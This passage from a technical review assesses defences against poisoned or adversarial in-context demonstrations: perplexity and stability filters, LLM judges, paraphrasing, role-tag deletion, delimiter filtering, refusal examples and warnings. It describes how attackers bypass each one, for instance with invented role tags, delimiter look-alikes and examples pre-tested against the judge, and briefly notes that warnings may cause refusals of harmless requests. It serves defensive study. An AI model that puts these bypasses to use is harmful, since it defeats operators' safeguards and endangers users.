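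ONION did worse against an attack that inserted a whole sentence. On film reviews, the attack's success rate against BERT fell only from 100% to 75.6%, compared with 38.1% for a single rare word. Each word in an ordinary sentence fits its neighbours, so deleting one does little to make the text more natural. *UOR* (2023) suggests that its attack also resisted ONION because it inserted multiple triggers, and the perplexity stayed high after any one of them was removed. The same may apply to a review with five words replaced by synonyms, none of which is very strange by itself.

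These weaknesses persist in tests on large language models. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) tested ONION against several backdoors planted in training. On news topics, one attack's success rate fell to between 26% and 50%, depending on the model, but two others stayed above 98%. The attacker had changed the model's weights in these tests, so the percentages don't apply to an attacker who can only edit demonstrations.

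### Looking for an answer that is too stable

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a filter for image classifiers that examines the model's answers instead of the naturalness of the input. The defender makes many altered copies of an input, for example by superimposing other images on it, and runs each through the model. The predictions for a clean input should vary, because the alterations destroy some of the evidence for the original answer. If a trigger controls the model, the predictions stay the same. For text, defenders make the copies by replacing a set share of the words with words from examples of other classes, according to *RAP* (2021).

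STRIP measures variation by entropy, −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c, where p_c is the share or probability of class c. If the model labels six of ten altered copies of a film review positive and four negative, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If it labels all ten negative, the entropy is zero, and STRIP flags the review as suspicious.

A stable answer is weaker evidence of poisoning when the prompt contains demonstrations, because good clean examples are also supposed to make the model's answers stable. An attack that shifts the probabilities a little with each example may also leave the answer as sensitive to rewording as before. STRIP works best against a trigger that overrides everything else in the prompt, and only some adversarial demonstrations work that way.

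### ONION and STRIP against renamed variables

Ge, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstration Attack against In-Context Learning for Code Intelligence*, tested both filters on tampered demonstrations. Their attack, DICE, assumes a malicious tool that supplies programmers with worked examples for a coding model. The tool usually gives good examples, which earns it a good reputation. When a chosen keyword appears in the code, the tool renames local variables in the examples to mislead the model. The example code still works and its label is still correct. Six evaluators with coding experience judged the changes more natural than those of two earlier attacks.

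One task was to decide whether a C function contains a vulnerability. With five demonstrations, the attack lowered the accuracy of StarChat, an open coding model with 16 billion parameters, from 60.3% to 14.6%. Random guessing would score about 50%. The effect on commercial models was smaller. Examples tuned on CodeLlama and transferred to GPT-4-turbo lowered the average quality scores for summaries of Java code by 24% with three demonstrations, and those for Python by less than 5%.

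Ge and colleagues then applied the filters to the whole set of demonstrations for StarChat. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) had already applied ONION to code, replacing ONION's usual language model with one trained on source code. The table gives attack success rates on the vulnerability task, in per cent.

| Demonstrations | No filter | After ONION | After STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
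| 1 | 21.55 | 11.81 | 14.80 |
| 3 | 40.12 | 33.85 | 35.50 |
| 5 | 50.02 | 49.11 | 42.34 |

ONION cut the attack's success by almost half with one malicious demonstration but barely reduced it with five. Ge and colleagues conclude that filters become much less effective as malicious demonstrations are added. Their figures support this for ONION but not clearly for STRIP, which was weak throughout, reducing success by 6.8, 4.6 and 7.7 points.

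ONION may have failed because programmers choose variable names fairly freely, so an unusual name is poor evidence of tampering. A variable also tends to occur several times, and deleting one occurrence leaves the others. The experiment can't confirm either explanation. It covers one model and one task, and, as in the advICL study, longer prompts contained more tampering as well as more examples. Ge and colleagues also don't report how often the filters altered clean code or how accurate StarChat was afterwards, so the one respectable result, ONION's with a single demonstration, may have involved damage to clean code or a loss of accuracy.

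### Fluent text with the wrong content

Wrong labels are even harder for these filters to detect. If an attacker changes the label of the review "The last scene had the whole row in tears" from "positive" to "negative", the review stays the same and the new label is a common word in the right place. If "positive" has an NLL of 0.5 and "negative" has one of 2, the average over a 12-token example rises by only 0.125, much less than the ordinary differences between reviews. ONION does no better, because there is no word in the review or label whose removal would make the text read more smoothly.

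The same is true of a harmful request followed by a fluent, compliant answer. Jain and colleagues set their threshold so that every plain request in AdvBench would pass, since they were looking for the nonsense attackers add to them. In a many-shot attack, a filter that scores the whole prompt may even become less likely to flag it as it grows. If the model that computes the perplexity responds to repeated demonstrations as Claude 2.0 did, each additional exchange will have lower perplexity than the last.

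A label-consistency check would address the first of these cases. The operator would ask a trusted model to label each stored review without showing it the existing label, then flag any review where the two labels differ. This would probably catch the review about the weeping audience, but it would miss every attack that leaves the labels correct, including synonym replacement, DICE and many hidden triggers.

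Whether filtering is worth doing depends on how much damage wrong labels cause, which varies with the task and the model. When He and colleagues gave GPT-4 random labels, it lost 2.6 points on film reviews and 8.6 on poems.

None of these studies tested a label check, but GPT-4's accuracy on the same tasks suggests how many false alarms one would raise. With clean demonstrations, GPT-4 classified 95.1% of film reviews and 72.4% of poems correctly. If it made the same errors as a checker, it would wrongly flag about 4.9% of correctly labelled reviews and 27.6% of correctly labelled poems. A newer model should make fewer mistakes, though no model can match every label on a task where people disagree.

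Better models won't help when the unusual labels are intentional. Suppose the film company wants "negative" to cover any review that contains a complaint, so that staff can follow it up. "A wonderful film, but the sound was far too loud" is then correctly labelled "negative", but the check will flag it. Examples like this are the most useful, because the model would give the wrong answer without them. If the operator discards every flagged example, the remaining ones mostly show labels the model would have given anyway.

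The operator can avoid some of this by giving the checker the company's written rules, if the examples come from a store the company controls. When the examples arrive in a user's message, any explanation of the labels comes from the same user, who may be the attacker. The operator then has to decide whether the application should follow unusual labels at all. A tool that sorts film reviews could ask the user to confirm them, since a mistake there does little harm.

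### Asking a second model

A second language model can judge the meaning of an example, so it could in principle detect a wrong label, a harmful reply or an instruction hidden in a review. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports recent error rates for such a judge, though for examples used to train a classifier. Some developers protect a chat model with a separate classifier that detects jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past the model's safety training. When a new jailbreak appears, the developer collects a few instances, has a language model write variations on them, and trains the classifier on the results. Anthropic has adopted this approach, called Rapid Response, among its safeguards.

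In this test, the attacker hid an instruction in some of the collected jailbreaks so that the model writing the variations would produce misleading training data. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the resulting classifier could flag up to 100% of harmless prompts of a targeted kind, or miss up to 96% of harmful prompts that contained a trigger.

The team had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and inexpensive model, inspect each jailbreak for hidden instructions before the variation step. They tested it on 300 clean jailbreaks and 18 poisoned ones from each of seven templates. The model wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean examples and missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones. The miss rate reached 24.1% for a template aimed at coding tasks.

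Repairing a flagged example was much harder than finding it. Trying to remove only the hidden instruction left 35% of the correctly flagged examples empty and 56% with remnants of the attack. An operator with plenty of examples would do better to discard each flagged example entirely.

It is unclear whether a judge would do better or worse on ordinary demonstrations. The clean examples here were themselves attacks on a model, so the judge had to separate one kind of hostile text from another, which is probably harder than spotting hostile text among film reviews. But the judge only had to find hidden instructions, which are more conspicuous than wrong labels or well-chosen synonyms. Huang and colleagues used fixed templates and regard their results as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. A judge also has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker could mislead it too.

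### What the error rates mean for a store of examples

Suppose the same rates applied to a store of 10,000 demonstrations, 1% of them poisoned. The judge would remove about 90 of the 100 poisoned demonstrations and 376 of the 9,900 clean ones.

| | Before screening | After screening |
|---|---|---|
| Clean examples | 9,900 | 9,524 |
| Poisoned examples | 100 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one poisoned example in 8 | 7.7% | 0.9% |
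| Chance of at least one in 100 | 63.4% | 10.2% |

If a share q of the store is poisoned, the chance of drawing at least one poisoned example in k draws is about 1 − (1 − q)^k. Screening lowers q from 1% to 0.108% and discards less than 4% of the clean store. For an application that uses eight examples per prompt, this reduces the chance of including a poisoned one about ninefold. With 100 examples, about a tenth of prompts would still include a poisoned one, although a single bad example among 100 will often have no effect on the answer.

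About four in five of the flagged examples would be clean. To recover them, staff would have to read all 466 flagged examples, which is feasible and far less work than reading 10,000. The share of false alarms grows as poisoning becomes rarer. With only ten poisoned examples in the store, the judge would flag about nine of them along with 380 clean ones, and a reviewer who had read dozens of false alarms in a row might start approving everything.

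The calculation also assumes that the attacker submits examples without knowing which ones the judge will miss. An attacker with access to the same judge could test them first and submit only those that pass. All 100 poisoned examples would then survive, while the judge would still discard 376 clean examples. The chance of drawing at least one poisoned example among eight would rise from 7.7% to 8.0%.

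The assumption of random draws is just as important. If the application uses a retriever instead, an attacker can write examples that resemble the queries they want to affect. Suppose all 100 poisoned reviews are about one film, which has only 20 clean reviews in the store. After screening at the same rates, about 10 poisoned and 19 clean reviews of the film remain. If a query about that film retrieves eight of these 29 at random, the chance that at least one is poisoned is about 98%, even though poisoned examples make up only about 0.1% of the store. Queries about other films would retrieve no poisoned reviews, so a test that averaged over all queries could easily miss the attack.

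## Does rewriting examples or removing chat role tags make them harmless?

An operator who can't tell which examples an attacker has altered can still change the form of all of them, hoping to destroy whatever the attack depends on. A program can reword each example before the model reads it. The company hosting the model can also delete role tags from a user's message, so an invented conversation no longer looks like a real one.

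### What a rewrite changes

Paraphrasing and back-translation are both meant to replace a text's exact tokens while keeping its meaning. In paraphrasing, a language model restates the text in other words. In back-translation, a program translates the text into another language and then back. Zhao and colleagues used German as the intermediate language, and *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations* (2023) used Chinese.

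Rewriting the prompt ought to work well against a suffix of nonsense tokens. The attacker chose those tokens for their effect on the model, and changing them will probably remove that effect. A paraphrasing model may leave them out altogether, since they mean nothing.

Paraphrasing a demonstration should leave a wrong label in place. Suppose an attacker has labelled "The last scene had the whole row in tears" as "negative". A paraphrase might be "By the final scene, everyone in our row was crying", and the label would still be "negative". Similarly, a compliant reply to a harmful request still complies after rewording. A paraphrasing model with safety training might refuse to reword such an exchange, but then it is working as a filter.

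It is harder to predict how rewriting will affect a review in which an attacker has swapped words or characters. Rewriting should undo the damage if it comes from the particular words the attacker picked, but an accurate paraphrase will keep any change the swaps made to the review's meaning.

### Paraphrasing the ICLPoison examples

He and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase the examples they had poisoned with ICLPoison. The table gives Llama2-7B's accuracy in per cent before and after paraphrasing.

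| Task | Clean | Random labels | Synonyms | Characters | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 88.6 → 83.1 | 82.1 → 85.4 | 18.5 → 52.1 | 26.8 → 60.2 | 20.4 → 80.2 |
| Grammatical acceptability | 63.8 → 65.2 | 55.5 → 53.9 | 15.3 → 36.5 | 22.7 → 50.6 | 13.6 → 58.5 |
| Emotion in tweets | 73.1 → 75.5 | 43.6 → 48.2 | 14.9 → 40.7 | 17.5 → 48.3 | 12.7 → 66.8 |
| Sentiment in poems | 62.9 → 63.7 | 51.4 → 52.1 | 18.1 → 34.3 | 23.3 → 43.7 | 17.2 → 55.2 |
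| News topics | 73.2 → 70.6 | 57.0 → 55.7 | 13.6 → 38.2 | 19.4 → 47.2 | 11.9 → 64.3 |

(For synonyms in tweets, the study gives the accuracy before paraphrasing as 14.9% here and 11.9% in its main results.)

Paraphrasing restored 83% to 90% of the accuracy lost to the suffixes, measured against accuracy with clean, unparaphrased examples. It restored 52% to 68% of the accuracy lost to changed characters and 36% to 48% of that lost to synonyms. With random labels, paraphrasing changed accuracy by less than five points on every task and lowered it slightly on two. These results fit the predictions for suffixes and wrong labels well.

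The synonym figures are harder to explain. He et al. write that synonym replacement resists paraphrasing because it preserves the text's meaning, but also that it is dangerous because it can alter the meaning. The second explanation fits the figures better. If the edited reviews had kept their meaning, their paraphrases should have read much like paraphrases of the originals, and the model should have done about as well with them. But its accuracy on film reviews was 52.1%, about the same as guessing.

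The way ICLPoison finds synonyms may be responsible. It looks for words with similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent how a word is used. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" often have similar embeddings because people use them in similar sentences. Some of the edited reviews may therefore have contradicted their labels, and an accurate paraphrase would have kept the contradiction. The study doesn't measure how often this happened.

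Paraphrasing clean examples lowered accuracy modestly, by 5.5 points on film reviews and 2.6 on news topics, and raised it slightly on the other three tasks. Accuracy on the grammar task rose by 1.4 points, although paraphrasing might have been expected to hurt it most. A paraphrasing model tends to correct bad sentences, which makes a correct label of "unacceptable" wrong. An operator should still be wary of rewriting examples whose labels depend on how the text is worded.

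The attacker in this experiment didn't expect anyone to paraphrase the examples. An attacker who did could paraphrase each candidate edit and keep those that still did damage, so the recovery rates are probably optimistic.

### Back-translation against hidden triggers

A hidden trigger has to appear in both the demonstrations and the query. If the model has learned to react to an exact phrase, rewording that phrase in either place should stop the trigger from working. But the trigger may still work after a translation that keeps the phrase's meaning if the model has learned to react to that meaning.

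Experiments with triggers an attacker had planted during training gave very uneven results. In *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, on a question-sorting task, one attack succeeded 7.74% of the time after back-translation of the query, and another succeeded 76.17% of the time.

Ren and colleagues tested back-translation against triggers in demonstrations. They report that it lowered the attack success rate by only 3.06 percentage points on average, and suggest that the model generalises from the trigger to text with a similar meaning. Individual results varied widely, and the table gives a few of them (success rates in per cent).

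| Model | What the attacker wanted | Before | After back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | A chosen news topic | 94.80 | 43.50 |
| Llama 2 7B | A chosen label for a film review | 93.26 | 66.56 |
| Llama 3 8B | A chosen label for a film review | 47.63 | 41.80 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | A refusal to answer | 30.00 | 41.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | An extra step in a maths solution | 98.33 | 98.41 |

Back-translation was more useful for classification than it was on average. On film reviews, it reduced the attack's success rate by 4 to 27 points on ten of eleven open models. This is still poor protection, since the rate stayed above 40% on all but one model.

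The maths results are the clearest case of a rewrite preserving the attack. The attacker adds an extra reasoning step to each worked solution, and the attack succeeds when the model copies that step into its answer. Any competent translation will include the step because it is part of the solution's meaning. After rewriting, the success rate on Llama 2 went from 86.28% to 86.13%.

The attacks were much weaker on GPT-4o, the newest commercial model in the study. The film-review attack succeeded 7.16% of the time without a defence and 5.76% with back-translation. The rate without a defence was already too low to judge how well back-translation works. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

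### How a pasted conversation passes for a real one

Rewording does little against a many-shot attack because the demonstrations are fluent and mean exactly what the attacker intends. The host can instead try to change who appears to have written the demonstrations.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) explains why role tags might matter. During post-training, a chat model learns to treat text differently according to its role. Text with the system tag is authoritative. Text with the user tag may contain anything, including rude words, mistakes and harmful requests. Text with the assistant tag is usually the model's own output, which training rewards for being helpful and staying within limits. A harmful reply with an assistant tag is therefore stronger evidence about how the assistant behaves than the same words in a user's message.

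The model has no separate record of the conversation, so tags that a user types into a message look the same to it as real ones.

The host can prevent this by deleting the tags from every user message before adding its own. In many chat models the tags are reserved tokens used only to mark roles. Ordinary writing rarely contains them, so deleting them does little harm.

Rewriting examples or removing role tags only helps if the host controls what reaches the model. Anyone who downloads an open model can assemble the prompt however they like. Some APIs also let the caller supply earlier assistant turns as separate fields, so there are no typed tags to delete. Anil and colleagues note that the basic many-shot attack needs this kind of API access, because ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert an invented conversation history.

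An attacker who can't use the real tags can make up others. A film script identifies speakers using only a name before each line, and a reader works out the convention almost at once. A host can't delete every word that might serve as a label without damaging interviews, scripts and transcripts that users paste in for good reasons.

### Filtering reserved delimiters

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) includes a similar filter in its defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in data that an application passes to a model. StruQ takes the developer's instruction and the untrusted data as separate inputs. A program then joins them, with reserved tokens as delimiters to mark where each part begins, and deletes any copies of those delimiters from the data.

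The program repeats the deletion until the text stops changing, because an attacker can place one delimiter inside another. A single pass would delete the inner one and join the two halves of the outer one into a working delimiter. The program also deletes double hash marks, which the team found an attacker could substitute for the reserved token with some success.

One attack in their tests closely resembles a pasted conversation. The attacker writes a fake answer to the developer's instruction, then adds what looks like a new instruction. When the attacker used the real delimiters, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on an undefended Llama-7B.

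Chen and colleagues also tested nine imitations of the delimiters, including versions with a typo, different capitals or a missing colon. These succeeded between 61% and 92% of the time on the undefended model. The filter would have caught only one of the nine, so deleting the exact delimiters would have achieved little by itself.

StruQ countered the near-misses by fine-tuning the model on data that contained misplaced instructions, paired with answers that ignored them. The success rate of every near-miss fell to 1% or less. The trained model still obeyed the real delimiters, which it had learned to trust, so the filter was still needed to keep attackers from using them.

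StruQ isn't meant for chatbots, whose users would have to mark which parts of their messages were instructions, and it isn't designed to stop jailbreaks. It is also unclear how it would handle demonstrations, since it was tested only against hidden commands. If the developer of the film-review classifier put retrieved examples in the instruction part, the model would give a poisoned one the same authority as the developer's instructions. If the examples went in the data part, the model's training to ignore commands there might not help, because a review with the wrong label contains no command.

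### Changing the tags on Claude 2.0

Anil and colleagues tested whether a many-shot attack still works when the attacker doesn't use the standard format, for example to avoid a monitor that looks for it. They tried three changes on Claude 2.0: swapping the user and assistant tags, translating them into another language, and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". The demonstrations showed an assistant insulting its user, and the team measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an insulting reply.

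The changes moved the intercept substantially but left the slope about the same, so an attacker with enough room in the prompt could still get the model to produce the insult.

The changes also seemed to help the attacker. Anil and colleagues suggest that the new formats may have been unlike anything in the model's safety training, so the training had less effect on them. In the earlier invented example, where C is 4 and α is 0.5, the NLL reaches 1 after 16 demonstrations. If a new format lowered C to 3, the NLL would reach 1 after only 9. A host that forces attackers to abandon the standard tags could therefore make the attack easier.

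The team also found that the model's internal representations of the substitute tags came to resemble those of the real user and assistant tags as the demonstrations accumulated. This suggests that a model can infer from the pattern which label belongs to which speaker if the prompt contains enough examples, as it does in a many-shot attack.

The format test used only insults and measured only the probability of particular replies. It doesn't show how often the model would have answered with an insult under each format, or how the changes affect requests for dangerous information.

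### Invented tags on Llama 3.1

Ackerman and Panickssery got a more favourable result, at least for harmful questions. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they compared attacks that used the model's real role tags with attacks that used invented ones. The invented tags simulated an attack by someone who knows that the host deletes the real ones. For each prompt, a program picked plausible-looking tags at random and used them throughout.

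The team built attacks from three sets of harmful questions and one set of harmless questions with insulting answers, which came from the work of Anil and colleagues. Each set supplied 100 attacks. The longest prompts had 48 demonstrations, except in the third harmful set, where only 28 would reliably fit. Two language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, judged whether each reply was appropriate.

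The table gives the percentage of appropriate replies before the team did any fine-tuning of its own. Where the judges differed, it gives both figures as a range.

| Question set | Demonstrations | Real tags | Invented tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | 48 | 54–56 | 99 |
| Harmful 2 | 48 | 71 | 100 |
| Harmful 3 | 28 | 78–79 | 100 |
| Insults | 48 | 3–4 | 27–46 |

Removing the real chat role tags almost eliminated the attack for harmful questions, but for insults, more than half of the replies were still inappropriate. The judges' estimates of that share differed by 19 points.

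Shorter attacks with insults showed no sign of being weaker when the attacker invented the role tags instead of using the real ones. With no demonstrations, both judges rated 98% of the replies appropriate. Four demonstrations with real tags reduced this to 58%, and four with invented tags reduced it to 49% according to one judge and 60% according to the other.

The two studies conflict less than these percentages suggest. Ackerman and Panickssery describe the slope as flatter with invented tags across their four sets, but their fitted slope for insults was −0.013 with either kind of tag. Anil and colleagues, who also used insults, found an unchanged slope too. The studies differ in the direction the curve moved. Invented tags made the insulting reply less probable on Llama 3.1, while the new formats seemed to make it more probable on Claude 2.0. The slope did flatten on Ackerman and Panickssery's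 three harmful sets, but the format test on Claude 2.0 included no comparable sets.

### Did the small model understand the tags?

Ackerman and Panickssery speculate that the model resisted partly because it was not very capable. An 8-billion-parameter model may not work out that an unfamiliar pair of tags stands for a user and an assistant. It would then read the demonstrations as unstructured text, treat the last question as if it stood alone, and refuse to answer it. If so, the 99% reflects both the model's confusion and the strength of the defence.

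This is difficult to rule out because the team told the judges to ignore whether a reply was thorough or clever and to decide only whether it went against a typical model's safety training. A muddled but harmless reply would therefore be judged safe.

The model copied insults often enough under invented tags to suggest that it understood something of the pattern. Insults may be easier to copy, though, because every answer has the same hostile tone, which the model can imitate without knowing who is speaking. Complying with a harmful request depends more on recognising that one speaker asks and the other ought to refuse. The model's safety training may also have covered harmful questions more thoroughly than insults, which would produce the same difference even if the tags caused no confusion.

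A stronger model would probably be less confused. Larger Claude 2.0 models often learned faster from demonstrations, and a model could learn what a tag means that way. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that, on larger models, removing the tags will compare less well with fine-tuning. Neither study includes a model from 2025 or later, so the near-perfect scores on harmful questions are a poor guide to what a current model would do.

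A host could check this on its own model by putting the same invented tags around harmless demonstrations, such as the labelled film reviews. If the model learns the task from them but still refuses the harmful requests, it isn't refusing because it can't read the format. If it can't learn the task either, the defence may stop working when the host upgrades to a better model.

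## Can warnings or good examples outweigh the bad ones?

An operator can also leave the suspect demonstrations in place and add text to counteract them. The operator then doesn't have to decide which examples are poisoned, and can use this approach even without being able to change the model's weights. The added text might be a warning, a few refusals of harmful requests, or some correctly labelled film reviews to offset tampered ones. If demonstrations work as evidence about what the model should do next, the operator has to find out how much good evidence offsets the bad.

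### Demonstrations of refusal

Wei and colleagues proposed In-Context Defense in 2023, alongside their attack with harmful demonstrations. The operator collects a few harmful requests, puts each one to a safety-trained model without any attack, and saves the refusal. These pairs then go in front of every conversation, so the model reads

(x1, refusal 1, ..., xk, refusal k, user's message)

The same pairs serve every user. Wei and colleagues used only one or two, which added at most 2% to the running time.

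They support this small number with a theorem. It treats the model's replies as a mixture of a harmful distribution, with weight λ, and a safe one, with weight 1 − λ. A typical harmful reply is at least e^Δ times more probable under the harmful distribution than under the safe one, and the reverse holds for a safe reply. An attacker can bring the model's expected harmfulness within ε of the harmful distribution's by using k harmful demonstrations, where

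k ≥ (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε)) / Δ

For a defender who adds refusals, ln(1/(1 − λ)) replaces ln(1/λ). With λ = 0.001, ε = 0.1 and e^Δ = 2, the attacker needs 15 demonstrations and the defender 5. This comparison overstates the defender's advantage, because the defender's half of the theorem assumes a prompt with no attack in it. Without an attack, a model with λ = 0.001 is already within 0.001 of the safe distribution, so it needs no refusals. The theorem gives no number for a prompt that contains both refusals and harmful demonstrations.

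The table gives percentage attack success rates on AdvBench from a 2024 revision of the paper. Self-Reminder is an earlier defence that puts a safety instruction in the system message. In the rows marked "adaptive", the attacker had full access to the model and tuned a suffix with the defence already in the prompt.

| Attack | Model | No defence | Self-Reminder | 1 refusal | 2 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
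| Suffix tuned on other models | Vicuna-7b | 60 | 39 | 12 | 4 |
| Suffix tuned on other models | Llama 2 7B | 21 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewriting by a second model | Vicuna-7b | 59 | 50 | 51 | 48 |
| Rewriting by a second model | GPT-4 | 20 | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Suffix, adaptive | Vicuna-7b | 95 | 85 | 81 | 75 |
| Suffix, adaptive | Llama 2 7B | 38 | 36 | 26 | 20 |

Two example refusals stopped nearly all attacks that used borrowed suffixes on these two models, but they were much less effective against an attacker who had planned for them. General ability hardly changed. With two refusals, GPT-4's average on GLUE, a set of language tasks, went from 88.1 to 89.4, and Vicuna's went from 70.3 to 69.8. Such tasks rarely resemble harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, so the scores are little guide to how often the defended model would refuse those questions.

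None of these attacks used adversarial demonstrations. Wei and colleagues tested such demonstrations once, on Vicuna-7b, placing the refusals before the attacker's harmful examples.

| Refusals | 1 harmful example | 5 harmful examples | 10 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 45 | 87 |
| 1 | 2 | 38 | 59 |
| 2 | 1 | 36 | 56 |

The defence nearly always worked against a single harmful example, but with ten, the attack still succeeded more than half the time. The second refusal lowered the attack's success by only three points in that case.

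### Twenty refusals against 205 harmful examples

Anil and colleagues tried the same defence against much longer attacks on Claude 2.0. They recorded the model's refusals of 20 harmful questions, checked each one by hand, and put all 20 in front of prompts with 8 to 205 harmful demonstrations. With 205 demonstrations, the attack success rate fell only from 61% to 54%.

(They describe the test questions in two ways, as belonging to the deception category and as 256 questions from every category. The second description fits better. With 205 demonstrations and no defence, Claude 2.0 complied with 72.7% of deception requests in their main experiment, while the average over the four categories was 59.2%.)

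The attacker's examples outnumbered the refusals by about ten to one, which may explain why the refusals did so little, though the team did not test this by varying the number of refusals. A rough estimate of each refusal's effect can be made from the main results. Averaged over the four categories, the attack's success rate rose from 46.1% with 128 harmful demonstrations to 59.2% with 205. If each refusal had cancelled one harmful example, the attack would have performed as though it had 185, and its success rate would have dropped by about three percentage points. It dropped by seven, so each refusal seems to have cancelled roughly two harmful examples, although with 256 questions a difference of a few points could be chance.

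The ratio can't be the whole explanation, because one refusal against ten harmful examples is nearly the same ratio, and it lowered the attack's success by 28 points on Vicuna-7b. The experiments also differ in the model used and in the distance between the refusals and the final question. Anil and colleagues accept that more refusals might counter a longer attack, but consider it impractical to keep adjusting a defence to the attack's size.

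Their other defence, a warning, worked far better. Before the user's text, they added a paragraph warning Claude that the question might be a trick but might also be harmless. After the question, they added a one-line reminder to answer only if doing so did not conflict with Claude's principles. With 205 harmful demonstrations, this lowered the attack success rate from 61% to 2%, and the rate stayed low at every length they tested.

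The warning states a rule instead of demonstrating one, and part of it comes after the question. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences, but position probably matters. Self-Reminder also states a rule, but only in the system message, and it mostly did worse than a single refusal in tests by Wei and colleagues. When Zhou and colleagues put a standard instruction to be helpful, respectful and honest in the system prompt, an attack on Vicuna-7b succeeded 92.2% of the time, compared with 76.1% without the instruction. Testing each half of the warning alone would help show whether position matters.

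Anil and colleagues did not measure how the warning affects ordinary use, and leave that to future work. A model warned before and after every question that someone may be tricking it could start refusing to help with chemistry homework. They also tested only one model, from 2023, and used the standard many-shot attack, not one rewritten to counter the warning. An operator could reasonably try the warning, but should measure how often the model refuses harmless requests before relying on it.

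### Before or after the tampered examples

Zhou and colleagues tested both positions against their hijacking attack, which appends optimised tokens to each demonstration. The tokens still work when the attacker moves them to other demonstrations, and tokens tuned on one collection of film reviews also work on another, so an attacker can prepare them once and reuse them.

The defender adds a few untampered demonstrations of the same task (two, for example), either before the tampered ones or between them and the query. In the film-review test, the attacker wanted every review labelled positive. The table gives the percentage of negative SST-2 reviews labelled correctly when the prompt contains four tampered demonstrations. ONION, the filter that deletes words that don't fit, is the baseline.

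| Model | No attack | Attack, no defence | Clean examples before | Clean examples after | ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7b | 93.8 | 2.0 | 56.0 | 33.8 | 17.6 |
| Vicuna-7b | 81.4 | 19.0 | 69.6 | 17.8 | 67.4 |
| LLaMA-13b | 88.0 | 13.4 | 68.4 | 13.2 | 23.6 |
| LLaMA3.1-8b | 91.6 | 8.2 | 41.8 | 43.8 | 8.0 |

Clean examples recovered between 40% and 81% of the lost accuracy when placed first, but did not help Vicuna-7b or LLaMA-13b when placed last. The older models did better with clean examples first, but in that position the newest model, LLaMA3.1-8b, recovered the least and still classified most negative reviews as positive. It did better on the second collection of reviews, where its accuracy on negative reviews rose from 33.8% to 74.5% with clean examples first and to 72.8% with them last.

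For harmful requests, the better position was the opposite one. The next table gives attack success rates, in per cent.

| Model | Tampered examples | No defence | System instruction | Clean examples before | Clean examples after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 2 | 76.1 | 92.2 | 57.9 | 4.4 |
| Vicuna-7b | 4 | 97.2 | 97.8 | 86.0 | 4.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 2 | 90.5 | 71.3 | 28.0 | 4.9 |
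| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 4 | 98.9 | 97.8 | 93.6 | 8.6 |
| LLaMA3.1-8b-Instruct | 2 | 28.6 | 7.6 | 10.7 | 4.1 |
| LLaMA3.1-8b-Instruct | 4 | 62.0 | 43.4 | 66.4 | 9.3 |

Clean examples placed immediately before the query kept the attack's success rate below 10% on all three models. When the clean examples came first in the prompt, they lost most of their effect if the attacker used four tampered examples instead of two, and on LLaMA3.1-8b-Instruct they made the longer attack slightly more successful. Clean examples could also make a weak attack succeed more often. On the same model, four harmful demonstrations without added tokens succeeded 1.5% of the time on their own, 10.1% with clean examples before them, and 3.9% with clean examples after them.

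A model may give extra weight to the most recent examples, which would explain the results on harmful requests but not those on film reviews. Zhou and colleagues don't resolve the conflict. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect could put clean examples in both places, as Anil and colleagues did with their warning, but this still needs testing. The figures on harmful requests don't show whether the examples placed last made the models refuse harmless requests.

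Putting anything between the demonstrations and the query requires locating the boundary between them. This boundary is already known when an application assembles its own prompt. A chat service that receives 200 invented exchanges and a question in one message would have to find it by parsing the message, but could add a warning after the whole message without parsing it.

### ICLShield and the two concepts

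Ren and colleagues designed ICLShield for hidden triggers. They start from what they call the dual-learning hypothesis. From a poisoned set of demonstrations S, the model learns two concepts at once, the real task (judge the review) and the backdoor (if the phrase appears, answer "negative"). Its output is a weighted average of what each concept predicts:

P(y | S, x) = P(y | x, task) × P(task | S, x) + P(y | x, backdoor) × P(backdoor | S, x)

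To support the hypothesis, they replaced the poisoned demonstrations with written instructions stating the task and the trigger rule. OPT-1.3B, a small open model, produced similar output probabilities with both prompts. This similarity is consistent with the hypothesis, but different internal processes could also produce it.

Next, they assume that on a query with the trigger, x̂, the task concept always gives the right answer and the backdoor concept always gives the attacker's. The probability of a successful attack is then

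1 / (1 + r), where r = P(task | S, x̂) / P(backdoor | S, x̂)

From this they derive an upper bound that depends only on the demonstrations:

probability of success ≤ 1 / (1 + R), where R = P(task | S) / P(backdoor | S)

They call R the concept preference ratio. If the two concepts are equally probable, R is 1 and the bound is 50%. If the task is nine times more probable, the bound is 10%. By Bayes' theorem, with m poisoned examples and n clean ones, R is proportional to

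[P(task) / P(backdoor)] × a^m × b^n

Here a is the probability of a poisoned example's label under the task concept divided by its probability under the backdoor concept, and b is the same ratio for a clean example. A defender can't change the first two factors but can increase n. Suppose b is 1.5 and R is 0.25, which puts the bound at 80%. Adding six clean examples multiplies R by about 11.4, to 2.85, and lowers the bound to 26%.

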